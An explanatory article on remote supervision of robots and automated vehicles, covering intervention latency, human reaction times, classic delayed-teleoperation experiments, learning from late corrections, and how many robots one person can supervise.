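# Remote Supervision of Fast Robots: What a Distant Human Can Decide and What the Robot Must Handle Itself

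## How long a remote intervention takes

A remote supervisor oversees one or more robots from a distance, watching through cameras and status messages and responding over a communication link, often an ordinary mobile network. This arrangement is attractive partly because of cost, since one person in a control room can look after several vehicles. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the conditions for making robotaxis and automated buses commercially viable. The drawback is delay, because the supervisor sees each event after it has happened and the response takes effect later still.

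*End-to-End Teleoperated Driving Video Transmission Under 6G with AI and Blockchain* (Benito Frontelo, Pérez and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in Spain and Portugal. In one example, an automated shuttle drove itself while a remote driver in a control centre watched its video. When an obstacle stood in the road, a blinking request for control appeared over the video. The shuttle's software handed over control, the driver steered around the obstacle with a gaming wheel and pedals, and the shuttle then resumed driving itself.

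The driver in this example did two of a remote supervisor's four jobs. Watching means following the robot's behaviour without commanding it. Direct control, called remote driving when the robot is a car, means the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates. Advising, which the car industry calls remote assistance, means sending information or a suggestion to a robot that keeps control of its own motion. Approval means giving a yes or no at a point where the robot waits, such as before a mission or before a stopped machine moves again. One person can combine several of these jobs. In *HATS* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an operator moves two robot arms directly while software runs two others. The operator can halt or correct the software-run arms by saying "pause", "retry" or "stop".

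A human who is watching or directly controlling a robot has to keep pace with it, but one who is giving advice or approval usually doesn't, because the robot has already slowed or stopped. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the usual sequence for a car, based on interviews with experts. The car begins moving to a minimal risk condition (the state of acceptably low risk that a robot enters when it cannot continue, such as a car parked at the roadside) and notifies the operator on the way. The operator connects, assesses the situation, and takes over only once the car is in a safe state, most likely a standstill.

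### Where the time goes

Intervention time is the time from an event at the robot to the physical effect of a human's response. It is a sum:

intervention time = sensing + encoding + uplink + display + noticing + deciding + acting + downlink + actuation

A camera captures the event, and a computer compresses (encodes) the picture so that the radio link can carry it. The uplink sends the picture from the robot to the supervisor's station, where another computer unpacks it and a screen shows it. The supervisor notices the event, decides what to do and moves a hand or foot. The downlink then sends the command back to the robot, where motors or brakes execute it.

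The figures below for the machine and network terms come from two sources. The review *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* collects example values from earlier work. Provost and colleagues took measurements on one test car over a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg. They put a small lamp in front of the car's camera, a light sensor on the operator's screen and a gyroscope on each of the two steering wheels, and they synchronised the clocks by GPS. The instruments were connected by cables, so the car stood still.

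| Term | *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* | Provost and colleagues, means on 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 17–33 ms | about 120 ms |
| Encoding and preparation | 17–50 ms | about 39 ms |
| Uplink | 25–50 ms | about 15 ms |
| Decoding | 17–32 ms | about 10 ms |
| Screen | about 44 ms | about 8 ms |
| Reading and processing the command | negligible | about 25 ms |
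| Downlink | 32 ms | about 10 ms |
| Actuation | about 50 ms, sensors included | about 270 ms |
| Sum without the human | roughly 200–290 ms | 499 ms |

The network accounts for a small part of the delay in both columns. In Luxembourg, the camera and the steering account for nearly 400 of the 499 ms. Provost and colleagues estimated both values by subtracting everything they could measure from the total. A machine with faster actuators than a car's steering would have a shorter actuation delay. The review also allows up to about 150 ms for jitter, the variation in delay from one packet to the next, and about 40 ms for a 4G connection to pass from one mast to another.

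Other measurements of the delay from camera to screen agree fairly well. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports 150 to 160 ms in most trials, with typical network delays of 18 to 20 ms on 5G and 2 to 3 ms on a short-range radio. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues calculated that a car at 30 km/h travels about 1.7 m before the camera image reaches the operator's screen, and concluded that their system allowed safe remote driving below 20 km/h.

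Encoding time depends partly on the chosen format. Benito Frontelo and colleagues compared H.264, a common video format that compresses heavily, with a stream of separate JPEG pictures. The JPEG stream arrived about 100 ms sooner but needed 57 megabits per second, compared with fewer than 4 for H.264.

In this literature, "end-to-end latency" often excludes the time a person takes to react. The 499 ms figure from Luxembourg includes no human reaction time. Benito Frontelo and colleagues include a term for human and vehicle reaction in their equation but exclude it from their measurements.

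### Noticing, deciding, acting

The fastest human responses come from the simplest tasks. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (*Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, 2015) asked 1,469 people to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The mean response time was 231 ms, or 213 ms after correction for hardware delays. Noticing the target took about 131 ms of this, and starting the finger's movement took most of the rest. Deciding took almost no time because the task had only one possible response.

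Drivers take longer to brake when an event is unexpected. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula et al., 2016) cites estimates of 0.70 to 0.75 s for a fully anticipated event, 1.25 s for an unexpected but common one such as the brake lights of the car in front, and 1.5 s for a surprise such as something entering the car's path. Drivers press the same pedal each time, so the extra 0.75 s or so between an anticipated event and a surprise goes mostly into noticing and deciding.

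A remote supervisor may begin an intervention with less awareness of the situation than someone on the scene would have. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2023) explains this with Endsley's 1995 model of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what they will do next. Each level depends on the one before it, so a person who perceives the scene less well through delayed video also understands and predicts it less well.

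The largest body of evidence on people who must suddenly take control of a machine concerns drivers seated in automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually take to be turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. An earlier analysis it cites, covering 520 cases, found an average takeover time of 2.72 s, and the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s.

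*Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of companies' reports on system failures during road tests in California, gives much shorter mean response times of 0.83 s for Google's test drivers and 0.84 s for those of Mercedes-Benz. But test drivers sit at the wheel to catch failures, and timing started only when the alert reached them, so these figures exclude the time needed to notice a problem unaided. The standard deviation at Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 s, larger than the mean, which suggests that some responses were very slow. The review of network latency gives a range of 0.2 to 3 s for remote operators. If a supervisor oversees many robots, a robot may also have to wait before the supervisor can begin to respond.

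### A worked example

As an illustration with hypothetical figures, suppose a person in another building is watching an industrial arm. The machine and network delays add up to 0.33 s, a little more than the review's total and less than the Luxembourg car's. The person needs another 0.5 to 1.0 s to notice, decide and press a stop button, which is quick compared with surprised drivers. The intervention therefore takes 0.83 to 1.33 s. An arm moving at 2 m/s travels 1.7 to 2.7 m in that time, and then needs further distance to brake.

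Most robot arms can complete a whole working movement in the time a remote intervention takes. By the time the supervisor's command takes effect, the arm has already hit or missed anyone who was within reach when the fault began.

### Why the slow messages matter more than the average

Any message could be the one that carries an emergency. If one in a hundred arrives too late, a supervisor who depends on that link will fail in about 1% of emergencies, even if the average delay is short. The failure rate can be higher in practice because slow messages come in clusters.

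For *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues drove a car some 70 times around loops of 4 to 6 km in Minneapolis and streamed its sensor data over commercial 5G. They compared the results with an industry association's targets of 100 ms for video and 20 ms for commands. The median network delay for raw images from one front camera was 73.5 ms, below the video target, but 8.7% of the frames spent more than 500 ms in the network. Late frames also delay the ones behind them, which have to queue in the car. When three cameras streamed at once, a sharp fall in the link's capacity raised the delay from 0.1 s to 4 s, in which time a car at 30 km/h travels 33 m. Such episodes could last more than 30 s.

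Compression helped a great deal. With H.265, a newer format than H.264, only 0.487% of frames took longer than 100 ms in total. At 30 frames a second, that is still about 526 late frames an hour, or 17 s of video. These would hardly disturb a driver if they were scattered singly, but if they came in one block, the driver would have no current picture for many seconds. Fezeu and colleagues warn that an emergency could fall within such a concentrated stretch of bad network. They traced many of the delays to handovers between masts. Some of these were needless switches back and forth as the car drove its loop and made turns, where a driver most needs to see.

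Commands travelled better, since they are small. Their median delay was 17.29 ms, although only 64% met the 20 ms target.

Human response times also have a long tail. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with a minority of drivers needing far longer than the mean, so they warn against designing for the average.

Engineers can reduce the danger of very long delays by making the robot stop when commands no longer arrive. The shuttle in Spain and Portugal stopped automatically when it had received no command for more than 300 ms. The later control protocol that Benito Frontelo and colleagues describe sends a command every 100 ms, so a 300 ms gap means about three missing commands in a row. This timer protects against a lost connection but not against a connected driver who reacts too late.

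### The criterion

The time available runs from the first detectable sign of a failure to the moment when no response can prevent it. **A human can be relied on to prevent a failure only if intervention time, at its slow end, is shorter than the time available.** A quick or lucky supervisor may succeed outside this limit, but nobody should build a safety case on that. Where to set the slow end is a judgement about how much harm the failure would do. Planning for 95 responses in 100 may be justified when the robot could drop a parcel, but not when it could crush a hand.

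Research on automated cars applies the same logic in different terms. Liang and colleagues treat takeover time as the lower limit for the "time budget" that a car must give its driver. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two cars gave less time than this. On average, the request to take over came 0.56 s before one car left its lane and 0.47 s before the other did. The mean reaction time was about 2.72 s, so the warnings gave drivers about a fifth of the time they needed or less. These drivers were in their seats, with no network delay to add to their reaction time.

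Warning earlier helps up to a point. According to Liang and colleagues, outcomes improve as the warning time grows past what the driver needs, then worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may mistake very early takeover requests for false alarms. A remote supervisor who receives early warnings from many machines could plausibly learn to do the same.

Meeting the criterion is also not enough. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that human intervention provides little protection when operators have time to act but lack the necessary information or authority.

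### Would faster networks solve the problem?

Many of the delays above come from today's mobile networks, but in the worked example a faster network would shorten the intervention only slightly. Suppose the network accounts for 0.08 s of the 0.33 s of equipment and network delay, which is the high end of the review's figures for uplink and downlink combined. Eliminating network delay would cut the intervention time from 0.83–1.33 s to 0.75–1.25 s, and the arm would still travel 1.5 to 2.5 m. Even if the cameras, computers, screens and motors also added no delay, the human would still take 0.5 to 1.0 s, during which the arm would travel 1.0 to 2.0 m.

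Switching from 4G to 5G in Luxembourg had an even smaller effect. The median delay, not counting the human, fell from 516 to 498 ms, and the arm moves less than 4 cm in those 18 ms. Provost and colleagues expected little difference because the 5G service they used shared its core network with 4G.

Better networks could still shorten the stalls of several seconds, which do more harm than the average delay. They could also carry lightly compressed video, which would avoid most of the 100 ms that heavy encoding adds. But three JPEG cameras need 171 megabits per second, and the best average uplink that Fezeu and colleagues measured was 77.7. Laser range-finder scans, which show the operator how far away things are, took a median of about 6 s each to cross the same network without data reduction. Low-speed remote driving stands to benefit from better networks, but *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental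 Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* finds that difficulties with orientation, timely response and workload persist even at delays of 150 to 250 ms. When a robot arm is about to strike someone, a better network doesn't shorten the time the operator needs to react.

### Layers of control

Engineers commonly divide robot control into layers that work at different speeds, and the criterion shows which layers a distant person can control. The time scales here are order-of-magnitude estimates.

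Motor control keeps joints and wheels on their commanded course by correcting them every few milliseconds to every few tens of milliseconds. *Social Humanoid* (Maluleke, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that runs at 50 Hz, or once every 20 ms, to make a human-shaped robot follow a planned movement. At that rate, a controller would make between 40 and 65 corrections during the intervention time of the worked example.

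Protective reactions take tens to a few hundred milliseconds. They include the protective stop, which a safety sensor or monitor triggers automatically, and the shuttle's 300 ms timer. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load, and an error in balance grows while the robot waits for instructions.

The task layer chooses and carries out movements such as a grasp or a lane change, on a scale from a few tenths of a second to minutes. Maluleke and colleagues ran most of this layer on computers outside the robot. The median time from camera frame to command was 308 ms with no human in the loop, so some off-board planning is too slow for protective work. Above the task layer, the mission layer decides where the robot goes, whether it starts and whether it resumes after a fault, on a scale from minutes to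 days.

The local controller, which is the control and safety equipment on or beside the robot that reacts without waiting for the remote link, therefore handles motor control and protective reactions. A person can make mission decisions almost regardless of delay. For the task layer, designers have to decide case by case, based on whether the robot can reach a slow boundary, a point at which it can safely wait for a human answer. For example, a shuttle that has stopped in front of an obstacle can safely wait one second or thirty for its remote driver.

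## Experiments on controlling a machine through a delay

Researchers began to study delayed control in the early 1960s, when engineers hoped to operate vehicles and mechanical arms on the Moon from Earth. A signal takes five to six seconds to travel to the Moon and back through a relay satellite, according to *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970). Nobody could shorten this delay much, so researchers tested how well people could work with it.

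### Move and wait

*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) describes one of the earliest experiments. Operators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) picked up a small block with a simple remote hand that could slide in two directions and grip. They worked without a delay and with delays of 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 s. The operators adopted a strategy now known as move-and-wait, in which they made a move without seeing its result, waited for the delayed view to catch up, and then made the next correction.

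This strategy makes the completion time predictable. In simplified form:

completion time = time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

Suppose a task takes 4 s without a delay. With a delay, the operator must stop and wait five times, and takes 0.2 s to react after each wait. The task takes 10 s with a delay of 1.0 s and 21 s with a delay of 3.2 s. The number of waits depends on how much precision the task requires, so Sheridan and Ferrell could predict delayed performance from measurements made without a delay.

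Black, whose thesis Sheridan supervised, repeated the work with a more realistic arm that copied the operator's hand movements in six degrees of freedom. He produced a 3.5 s delay by running videotape from one recorder to a second beside it. Three students practised for 4.5 hours each, then stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg in 360 trials, half of them with the delay. All three adopted move-and-wait without being told to, and the tasks took about ten times as long with the delay.

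Final positioning took a larger share of the time with a delay. Without the delay, the students could judge depth on the flat screen by moving an object back and forth around its target, but this was impossible when every movement took 3.5 s to appear. Holding still was also difficult because breathing alone could shift the control handle enough to spoil an alignment. The arm gave the students no force feedback, so they sometimes jammed the gripper against the table and needed several cycles of waiting to find out why it would not move.

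When a student's error spoiled the task, Black stopped the trial and repeated it later. His times therefore cover only successful attempts and do not show how much the delay raised the failure rate. That rate matters for a robot working near people, which may not get a second attempt as the students did after misplacing a block.

### When waiting stops helping

A simple model shows why operators stop moving. Let *e* be the distance between the gripper and its target, and suppose the operator corrects continuously, at a rate *K* times the error on the screen. If the picture is τ seconds old, then

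de/dt = −K e(t − τ)

and the error dies away only if Kτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of 3.5 s, the operator must correct at less than 0.45 times the visible error per second. Anyone who corrects faster is still pushing after the gripper has passed the target, and the swings grow. Real operators can anticipate, which the model ignores, but Ferrell and his co-workers found that even a 0.3 s delay upset the coordination of people who tried to move continuously.

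Move-and-wait, in which the operator sees the result of each move before making the next, avoids instability. If each move removes a fraction *a* of the error, the fraction left after *n* moves is (1 − a)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero for any *a* between 0 and 2. The delay doesn't appear in this expression, so a longer delay makes the task slower but not unstable, provided that nothing else moves during the wait.

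That condition does not hold for a process that keeps changing. If an error doubles every half second, it grows 128-fold during a 3.5 s wait, so a 1 mm deviation becomes nearly 13 cm before the operator sees the result of the last move.

Experiments with moving targets are as old as those with blocks. Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, asked people to follow a target whose motion combined four sine waves, the fastest of which repeated 16 times a minute at full speed. With a 1.9 s delay, a person would see this fastest component half a cycle late, on the opposite side of its swing from its current position, however long they waited.

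The most direct evidence comes from a study of remote surgery, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*. When the delay exceeded about 1.5 s, participants following a path began to alternate between moving and pausing, which kept them accurate but slowed them down. The researchers then set a pace and a 90 s time limit so that participants could no longer pause. Under these conditions, errors kept growing as the delay increased beyond 1.5 s, and some participants could not finish.

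### Supervisory control

Sheridan and Ferrell responded by moving the fast corrections to the robot. In supervisory control, the human gives a goal, such as picking up a block, and a computer beside the robot works out and corrects the movements. The computer can close the gripper, detect contact and adjust the grip without first sending each measurement to the human. The delay still affects sending the goal and receiving the report, but not each correction.

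Sheridan later recounted the method's origins in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, where he wrote that it also helped when the communication link had no delay. A robot may have to react faster than a distant person can to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object. He described a second computer on the human's side that helps with planning and displays the robot's progress. He noted that one such station could supervise many robots.

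Letting the operator feel the forces on the robot doesn't remove the need for local control. A control handle that pushes back with forces measured several seconds earlier moves the operator's hand in response to contact that may already have ended. Sheridan reported that both theory and experiment had shown that continuous delayed force feedback makes control unstable. He suggested feeding back only unexpected or large forces, for a brief period, while the system reduced or cut off the operator's commands.

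Supervisory control requires a robot that can complete part of the job alone, and early robots could do little on their own. Sheridan thought no general rule could determine what the person should control and what the computer should execute, so designers would have to decide for each task.

### Predictive displays and ROTEX

A predictive display can keep the human in direct control for longer. It sends each command to both the robot and a computer model, and immediately draws the model's response, often as a stick figure over the delayed video. The operator can watch the figure to make several moves before stopping to check them. If the operator then holds still for one round trip, the figure and the video image should line up, and any remaining gap means the model was wrong.

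Sheridan (1984) reported that this technique reliably shortened a variety of manipulation tasks at delays of 1 to 3 s. The abstract gives the reduction as "50-150 percent", but no task can become more than 100% shorter. The figure probably means that the tasks took 50 to 150% longer without the display, in which case the display saved between a third and three-fifths of the time.

*Sensor-Based Space Robotics* (Hirzinger, Brunner and colleagues, 1993) describes ROTEX, a small German robot arm that combined prediction with supervisory control. The arm flew in a closed experiment rack aboard the Space Shuttle Columbia in 1993. Commands and video passed through relay satellites and several ground stations, and the round trip took five to seven seconds. Operators on the ground worked with a graphic simulation of the arm and its surroundings that immediately showed the expected result of each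 command.

The simulation could not match the real rack exactly, so the arm corrected small differences itself. Its gripper carried laser range finders, touch sensors and small cameras, and sensors at the wrist measured force and torque. An operator could guide the simulated gripper roughly into place, and the on-board computer then used the sensor readings to align the real one or limit its contact force. In this way, the arm assembled a small truss and unplugged and reconnected an electrical connector.

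Catching a floating object was harder because the object kept moving while the signals travelled. Computers on the ground measured its position in the delayed video, estimated its motion and calculated where it would be when a command reached the arm. They sent the arm to that point, and the gripper caught the object. The catch is strong evidence that moving targets do not always require a local control loop.

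The prediction worked because a free-floating object in a closed rack drifts slowly and predictably unless something touches it. The team also had an accurate model of the arm and knew how old each picture was. If someone had pushed the object during the signal's round trip, the gripper would have gone to the wrong place, and the ground computers could not have corrected it for several seconds. Prediction would fail in the same way if a person stepped towards a robot.

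Practice helps too. The remote-surgery study found a strong learning effect, and Black's students overshot less as they gained experience. But the students had stopped improving by the time the measured trials began, and the delayed tasks still took ten times as long. With practice, an operator can learn how a familiar machine will respond, and therefore how far to move before waiting, but practice doesn't help the operator detect a disturbance before it appears on the screen.

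### Remote driving and the 300 ms figure

A driving scene is less predictable than the stationary block but more predictable than the person. The road stays still and the vehicle obeys known mechanics, but other road users act independently, and the vehicle keeps moving during every delay.

Early work on remote driving used very low speeds. In *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966) tested whether a predictor could help someone drive a vehicle through a delay of 2.6 s. Thirty people followed a course at 2, 3, 4 and 5 mph. During the delay, a vehicle travels 2.3 m at 2 mph and 5.8 m at 5 mph. A car at about 28 km/h covers 2.3 m in 300 ms. A delay that is manageable for a slow vehicle on an empty surface can therefore be far too long for a car in a street.

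Discussions of remote driving often give 300 ms as the limit on delay. A main source for this figure is *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* (Neumeier and colleagues, 2019), which reports a driving-simulator experiment with 28 participants. A delay of about 300 ms already worsened driving, and participants lost confidence in remote driving during the study. Variable delay did not necessarily make performance worse than constant delay, but it would be unsafe to extend this result to the stalls of several seconds that Fezeu and colleagues measured on a commercial network.

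The experiment found measurable harm at a delay of about 300 ms, but it doesn't show that shorter delays are safe or that longer ones make driving impossible. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* describes difficulties at 150 to 250 ms, below the supposed 300 ms limit. Other operators have abandoned continuous control of a simulated arm at 250 ms. A true limit would depend on speed, lane width, the behaviour of other traffic, and how many errors the designer will accept.

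In letters to companies including Waymo and Tesla, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited the Neumeier experiment as evidence that delays as small as 300 ms can reduce driving performance. This is a fair reading of the result, but the letters mainly concern remote assistance, in which staff advise the car, whereas the experiment's participants drove in a simulator. An adviser to a stationary car can usually take another 300 ms without harm. The Office objects that the line between advising and driving can be hard to see in practice, and that guidance based on an outdated picture may be unsafe. This objection is strongest when the car acts on the advice in moving traffic without checking the scene again.

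Results from 2025 and 2026 are also evidence against a single delay limit. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues expressed their safety limit as a speed rather than a delay, and the delay for the car in Luxembourg exceeded 300 ms before adding any human reaction time. But both results come from measurements of equipment, and neither establishes how often a remote driver would crash at a given delay.

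The 300 ms timer on the shuttle in Spain and Portugal does not limit the total delay, since a steady stream of commands could satisfy it even if each command responded to a picture that was one second old.

### Robots that learn from late corrections

A correction that comes too late to prevent an error can still help train the robot. In imitation learning, a robot learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by copying an expert. In one version, the robot acts while the expert watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake. The robot then trains on the recorded takeover.

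In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied what happens when the expert takes over late. If a robot drifts off its path and the expert acts only just before it hits a tree, the robot learns from the recording to avoid trees at the last moment, but it may not learn to stay on the path.

The experiment measured the effect of late interventions on a simulated humanoid, with a computer program as the expert because the humanoid was too difficult for people to control. Training sets of equal size gave an average reward of 4,165 when interventions came promptly and 3,343 when they came late, a drop of about 20%. The late data also produced about three times as many early terminations.

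The remedy is to estimate which actions before a takeover caused it. In the model, the expert intervenes when the errors within a recent window add up to more than a tolerance α. A distracted expert has a high α. After each takeover, the expert reports α on a four-point scale, where 1 is a minor mistake and 4 is a crash that has already happened or can no longer be prevented.

These reports let the program compare stretches of driving. Suppose the expert intervened in one stretch at tolerance 3 and let another pass at tolerance 2. The errors totaled more than 3 in the first and no more than 2 in the second, so the first was worse. If the expert had intervened in the first at tolerance 1 and let the second pass at tolerance 3, the program could not have ranked them. The program learns a penalty for each action from many such pairs, then trains the robot to copy the expert while avoiding actions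 with high penalties, even in situations the expert never demonstrated.

In a simulated motorway task with human experts, the share of runs that ended in a crash or with the car off the road or on the wrong side fell from 85% with the standard method to 34%. The car drove slightly slower on average. At a simulated intersection, the rate fell only from 45% to 40%. The motorway rate rose to 58% when Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' own ratings with rough target values, so the accuracy of the reports mattered.

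All of these tests took place in simulation, and the delay came from the experts, some of whom failed to react in time while others waited to see whether the car would recover. A network delay, unlike this one, could be measured with synchronised clocks, so the expert would not have to estimate it. The experts can also give their ratings after all the driving has finished, when a delay of minutes or hours does no harm.

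## Experiments on one person supervising many robots

In the delay experiments, each operator attended to one machine. A remote supervisor of several robots has two different jobs: watching all of them for trouble that nobody has pointed out, and answering those that have asked for help.

### Watching every robot

Suppose a supervisor has 10 video streams and looks at each for 2 s in turn, so a full round takes 20 s. An event in a stream that the supervisor isn't watching waits between 0 and 18 s for the next look, or 9 s on average. With *n* streams and *d* seconds per look,

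average wait = (n − 1) × d / 2

This wait adds to the intervention time of 0.83 to 1.33 s in the earlier worked example, making the total roughly ten times as long. A car at 30 km/h travels 75 m in 9 s. At the slow end, the wait exceeds 17 s for one event in 20.

A brief event may be over before the supervisor looks. If it is visible for 0.5 s, the supervisor can see it only if it begins during the 2 s look or in the half second before. The chance of seeing it is therefore 2.5 s out of 20 s, or 12.5%. This estimate is generous because it counts a glimpse of any length. If the supervisor has to see the whole event to recognise it, the chance falls to 7.5%.

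Shortening each look to 0.5 s cuts the average wait to 2.25 s and raises the chance of catching the brief event to 20%. But half a second is very little time to judge whether a robot is in trouble, and the calculation doesn't include the time the eyes need to move between streams.

Real supervisors also don't look at every stream equally. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked the eyes of 12 people as they watched recordings of two robots working in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. Each robot had three camera views, so participants had six views on one screen. They concentrated on a few, and their choices varied with the person and the scenario. A robot got more than its share of looks when it was handling objects precisely, and less than its share when it was driving or idle.

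That habit may suit someone watching a kitchen robot, but a mobile robot is most likely to hit someone while driving, and idleness can mean it is stuck. If the supervisor looks at a stream half as often as in the scanning example, for 2 s in every 40 s, an event that starts between looks goes unseen for 19 s on average.

Attention also has to last for a whole shift. Zhou and colleagues had participants talk aloud to the robots to keep them focused, even though each session lasted only eight minutes. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research showing that human supervisors tire and cannot focus effectively on many robots at once. The eye-tracking data from Zhou and colleagues show where people look, but the sessions were too short to measure such a decline, and the researchers did not count how many events participants missed.

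### Deciding when to step in

A supervisor who is looking at the right robot still has to decide whether it needs help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied this decision with 27 people: 11 novices, 11 with some background in robotics or AI, and 5 with substantial experience. Each person watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems, where it had to cover as much ground as possible in a limited time.

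The researchers recorded the robot's movements in advance, so every participant saw the same events. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel system by placing a waypoint, a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The run then ended, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

Novices intervened earlier than the other two groups, typically when the robot stopped or came close to a wall. More experienced participants gave it time to free itself. The robot covered more ground after help from the intermediate and experienced groups than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. Novices still rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as experienced participants (6.8) and well above the intermediate group (4.2). Eight of the 27 participants gave no rating.

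These differences are less certain than reported, because only five participants were experienced and the analysis appears to treat all 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four.

Waiting worked well in the tunnels because a stuck robot lost only time. One participant described waiting 10 to 20 s to see whether the robot would recover. If a robot is moving towards a person, a supervisor who waits that long will be too late. Supervisors who get used to waiting during harmless failures could therefore wait too long during dangerous ones.

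In one tunnel system, the robot made an error without getting stuck. At a junction late in the run, it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Few participants noticed, even though they had only one robot to watch. An error like this is hard to notice because the robot keeps moving smoothly. In this tunnel system, the robot covered more ground alone than with human help.

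### How many robots one person can serve

If robots ask for help, the supervisor doesn't have to search for trouble, and the time needed to answer limits how many robots one person can supervise. This limit depends on neglect time and interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long an unattended robot stays above a set minimum level of effectiveness. Interaction time is how long one intervention takes.

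Suppose a delivery robot works for 300 s and then needs 30 s of help. It takes up 30 s of the supervisor's time in every 330 s, or about 9%. The supervisor can therefore serve 11 such robots in rotation. This number is the fan-out, the number of robots one person can serve before robots must queue for attention:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

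The added one represents the robot the supervisor is helping while the others work. In remote driving, neglect time is close to zero, so fan-out is close to one.

Olsen and Wood use a slightly different formula in *Fan-out*, dividing activity time by interaction time. Activity time includes any part of the intervention during which the robot keeps working. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, so the two formulas agree for a car. If the delivery robot must stand still while being helped, Olsen and Wood's formula gives 10 instead of 11, because one of the 11 robots is always standing still.

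A higher fan-out does not always mean that more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich note that designers can lengthen neglect time simply by slowing the robot down, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. One person could then serve more robots, but each would work more slowly.

Neglect time is also difficult to measure in advance. Olsen and Wood first tried placing simulated robots at random locations, giving them random goals and timing how long they made progress. These times were much longer than the neglect times in actual use. Users saw dead ends coming and redirected the robots before they got stuck. They also gave the robots shorter tasks because they didn't trust them with longer ones. A company that tests its robots unattended could therefore overestimate how many one person can supervise.

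Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use the related idea of neglect tolerance to work out how a supervisor can use the time when a robot does not need attention. But some of that time is taken up if the supervisor has to keep track of other robots.

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking the robots and choosing one, understanding its situation, working out a solution, and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots in more varied situations. If the 30 s in the example cover only the solution and the command, and the supervisor needs another 20 s to understand what has happened, the fan-out falls from 11 to 7. If checking and choosing also add 2 s per robot in the fleet, it falls to just under 6.

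### Waiting for the supervisor

The fan-out formula assumes that robots request help in perfect rotation. In practice, two robots may request help within seconds of each other, and then none may for several minutes. The table shows the effect in a standard queueing model, which keeps the original averages of 300 s of neglect time and 30 s of interaction time but varies both randomly (with exponential distributions).

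| Robots | Share of the supervisor's time spent helping | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 6 s |
| 6 | 52% | 19 s |
| 11 | 84% | 64 s |
| 16 | 98% | 161 s |

With 11 robots, the number given by the formula, the average wait is more than twice as long as the intervention. The supervisor is still idle for 16% of the time, because spare time in quiet periods cannot be used in busy ones. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found evidence in a computer simulation that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

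The table assumes that each robot gets into trouble independently. Waits can be far longer when one cause affects many robots at once, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

Fan-out therefore measures how many robots a person can keep working, not whether that person can prevent accidents. A delivery robot parked safely on a pavement can wait 64 s for help, but even the 6 s wait in a fleet of three is too long for a robot about to hit someone.

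### Several requests at once

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do when several requests arrive together. In the experiment, 23 people aged 18 to 28, none with expertise in remote control, guided simulated self-driving cars through road works. One to four cars sent requests at once, and the participant had 120 s to get all of them through. Participants could guide only one car at a time but could watch a second on a side display. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, but a car that ran out of instructions stopped and held up the traffic behind it.

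Participants used three interfaces. In path planning, the participant picked one of up to three paths offered by the car. In waypoint guidance, the participant clicked a series of points for the car to follow. In trajectory guidance, the participant drew the path with the mouse. Each car had to travel 600 m, with the first 200 m already planned. At the initial zoom level, this required at least three inputs with path planning, seven with waypoints and ten with drawing.

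Missed requests and neglected time both increased with the number of cars. Colley and colleagues define neglected time as the time a stopped car waits while the participant isn't working on it. Mean workload, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Drawing had the most missed requests and the longest neglected time, and the gap in missed requests widened sharply when four cars sent requests at once.

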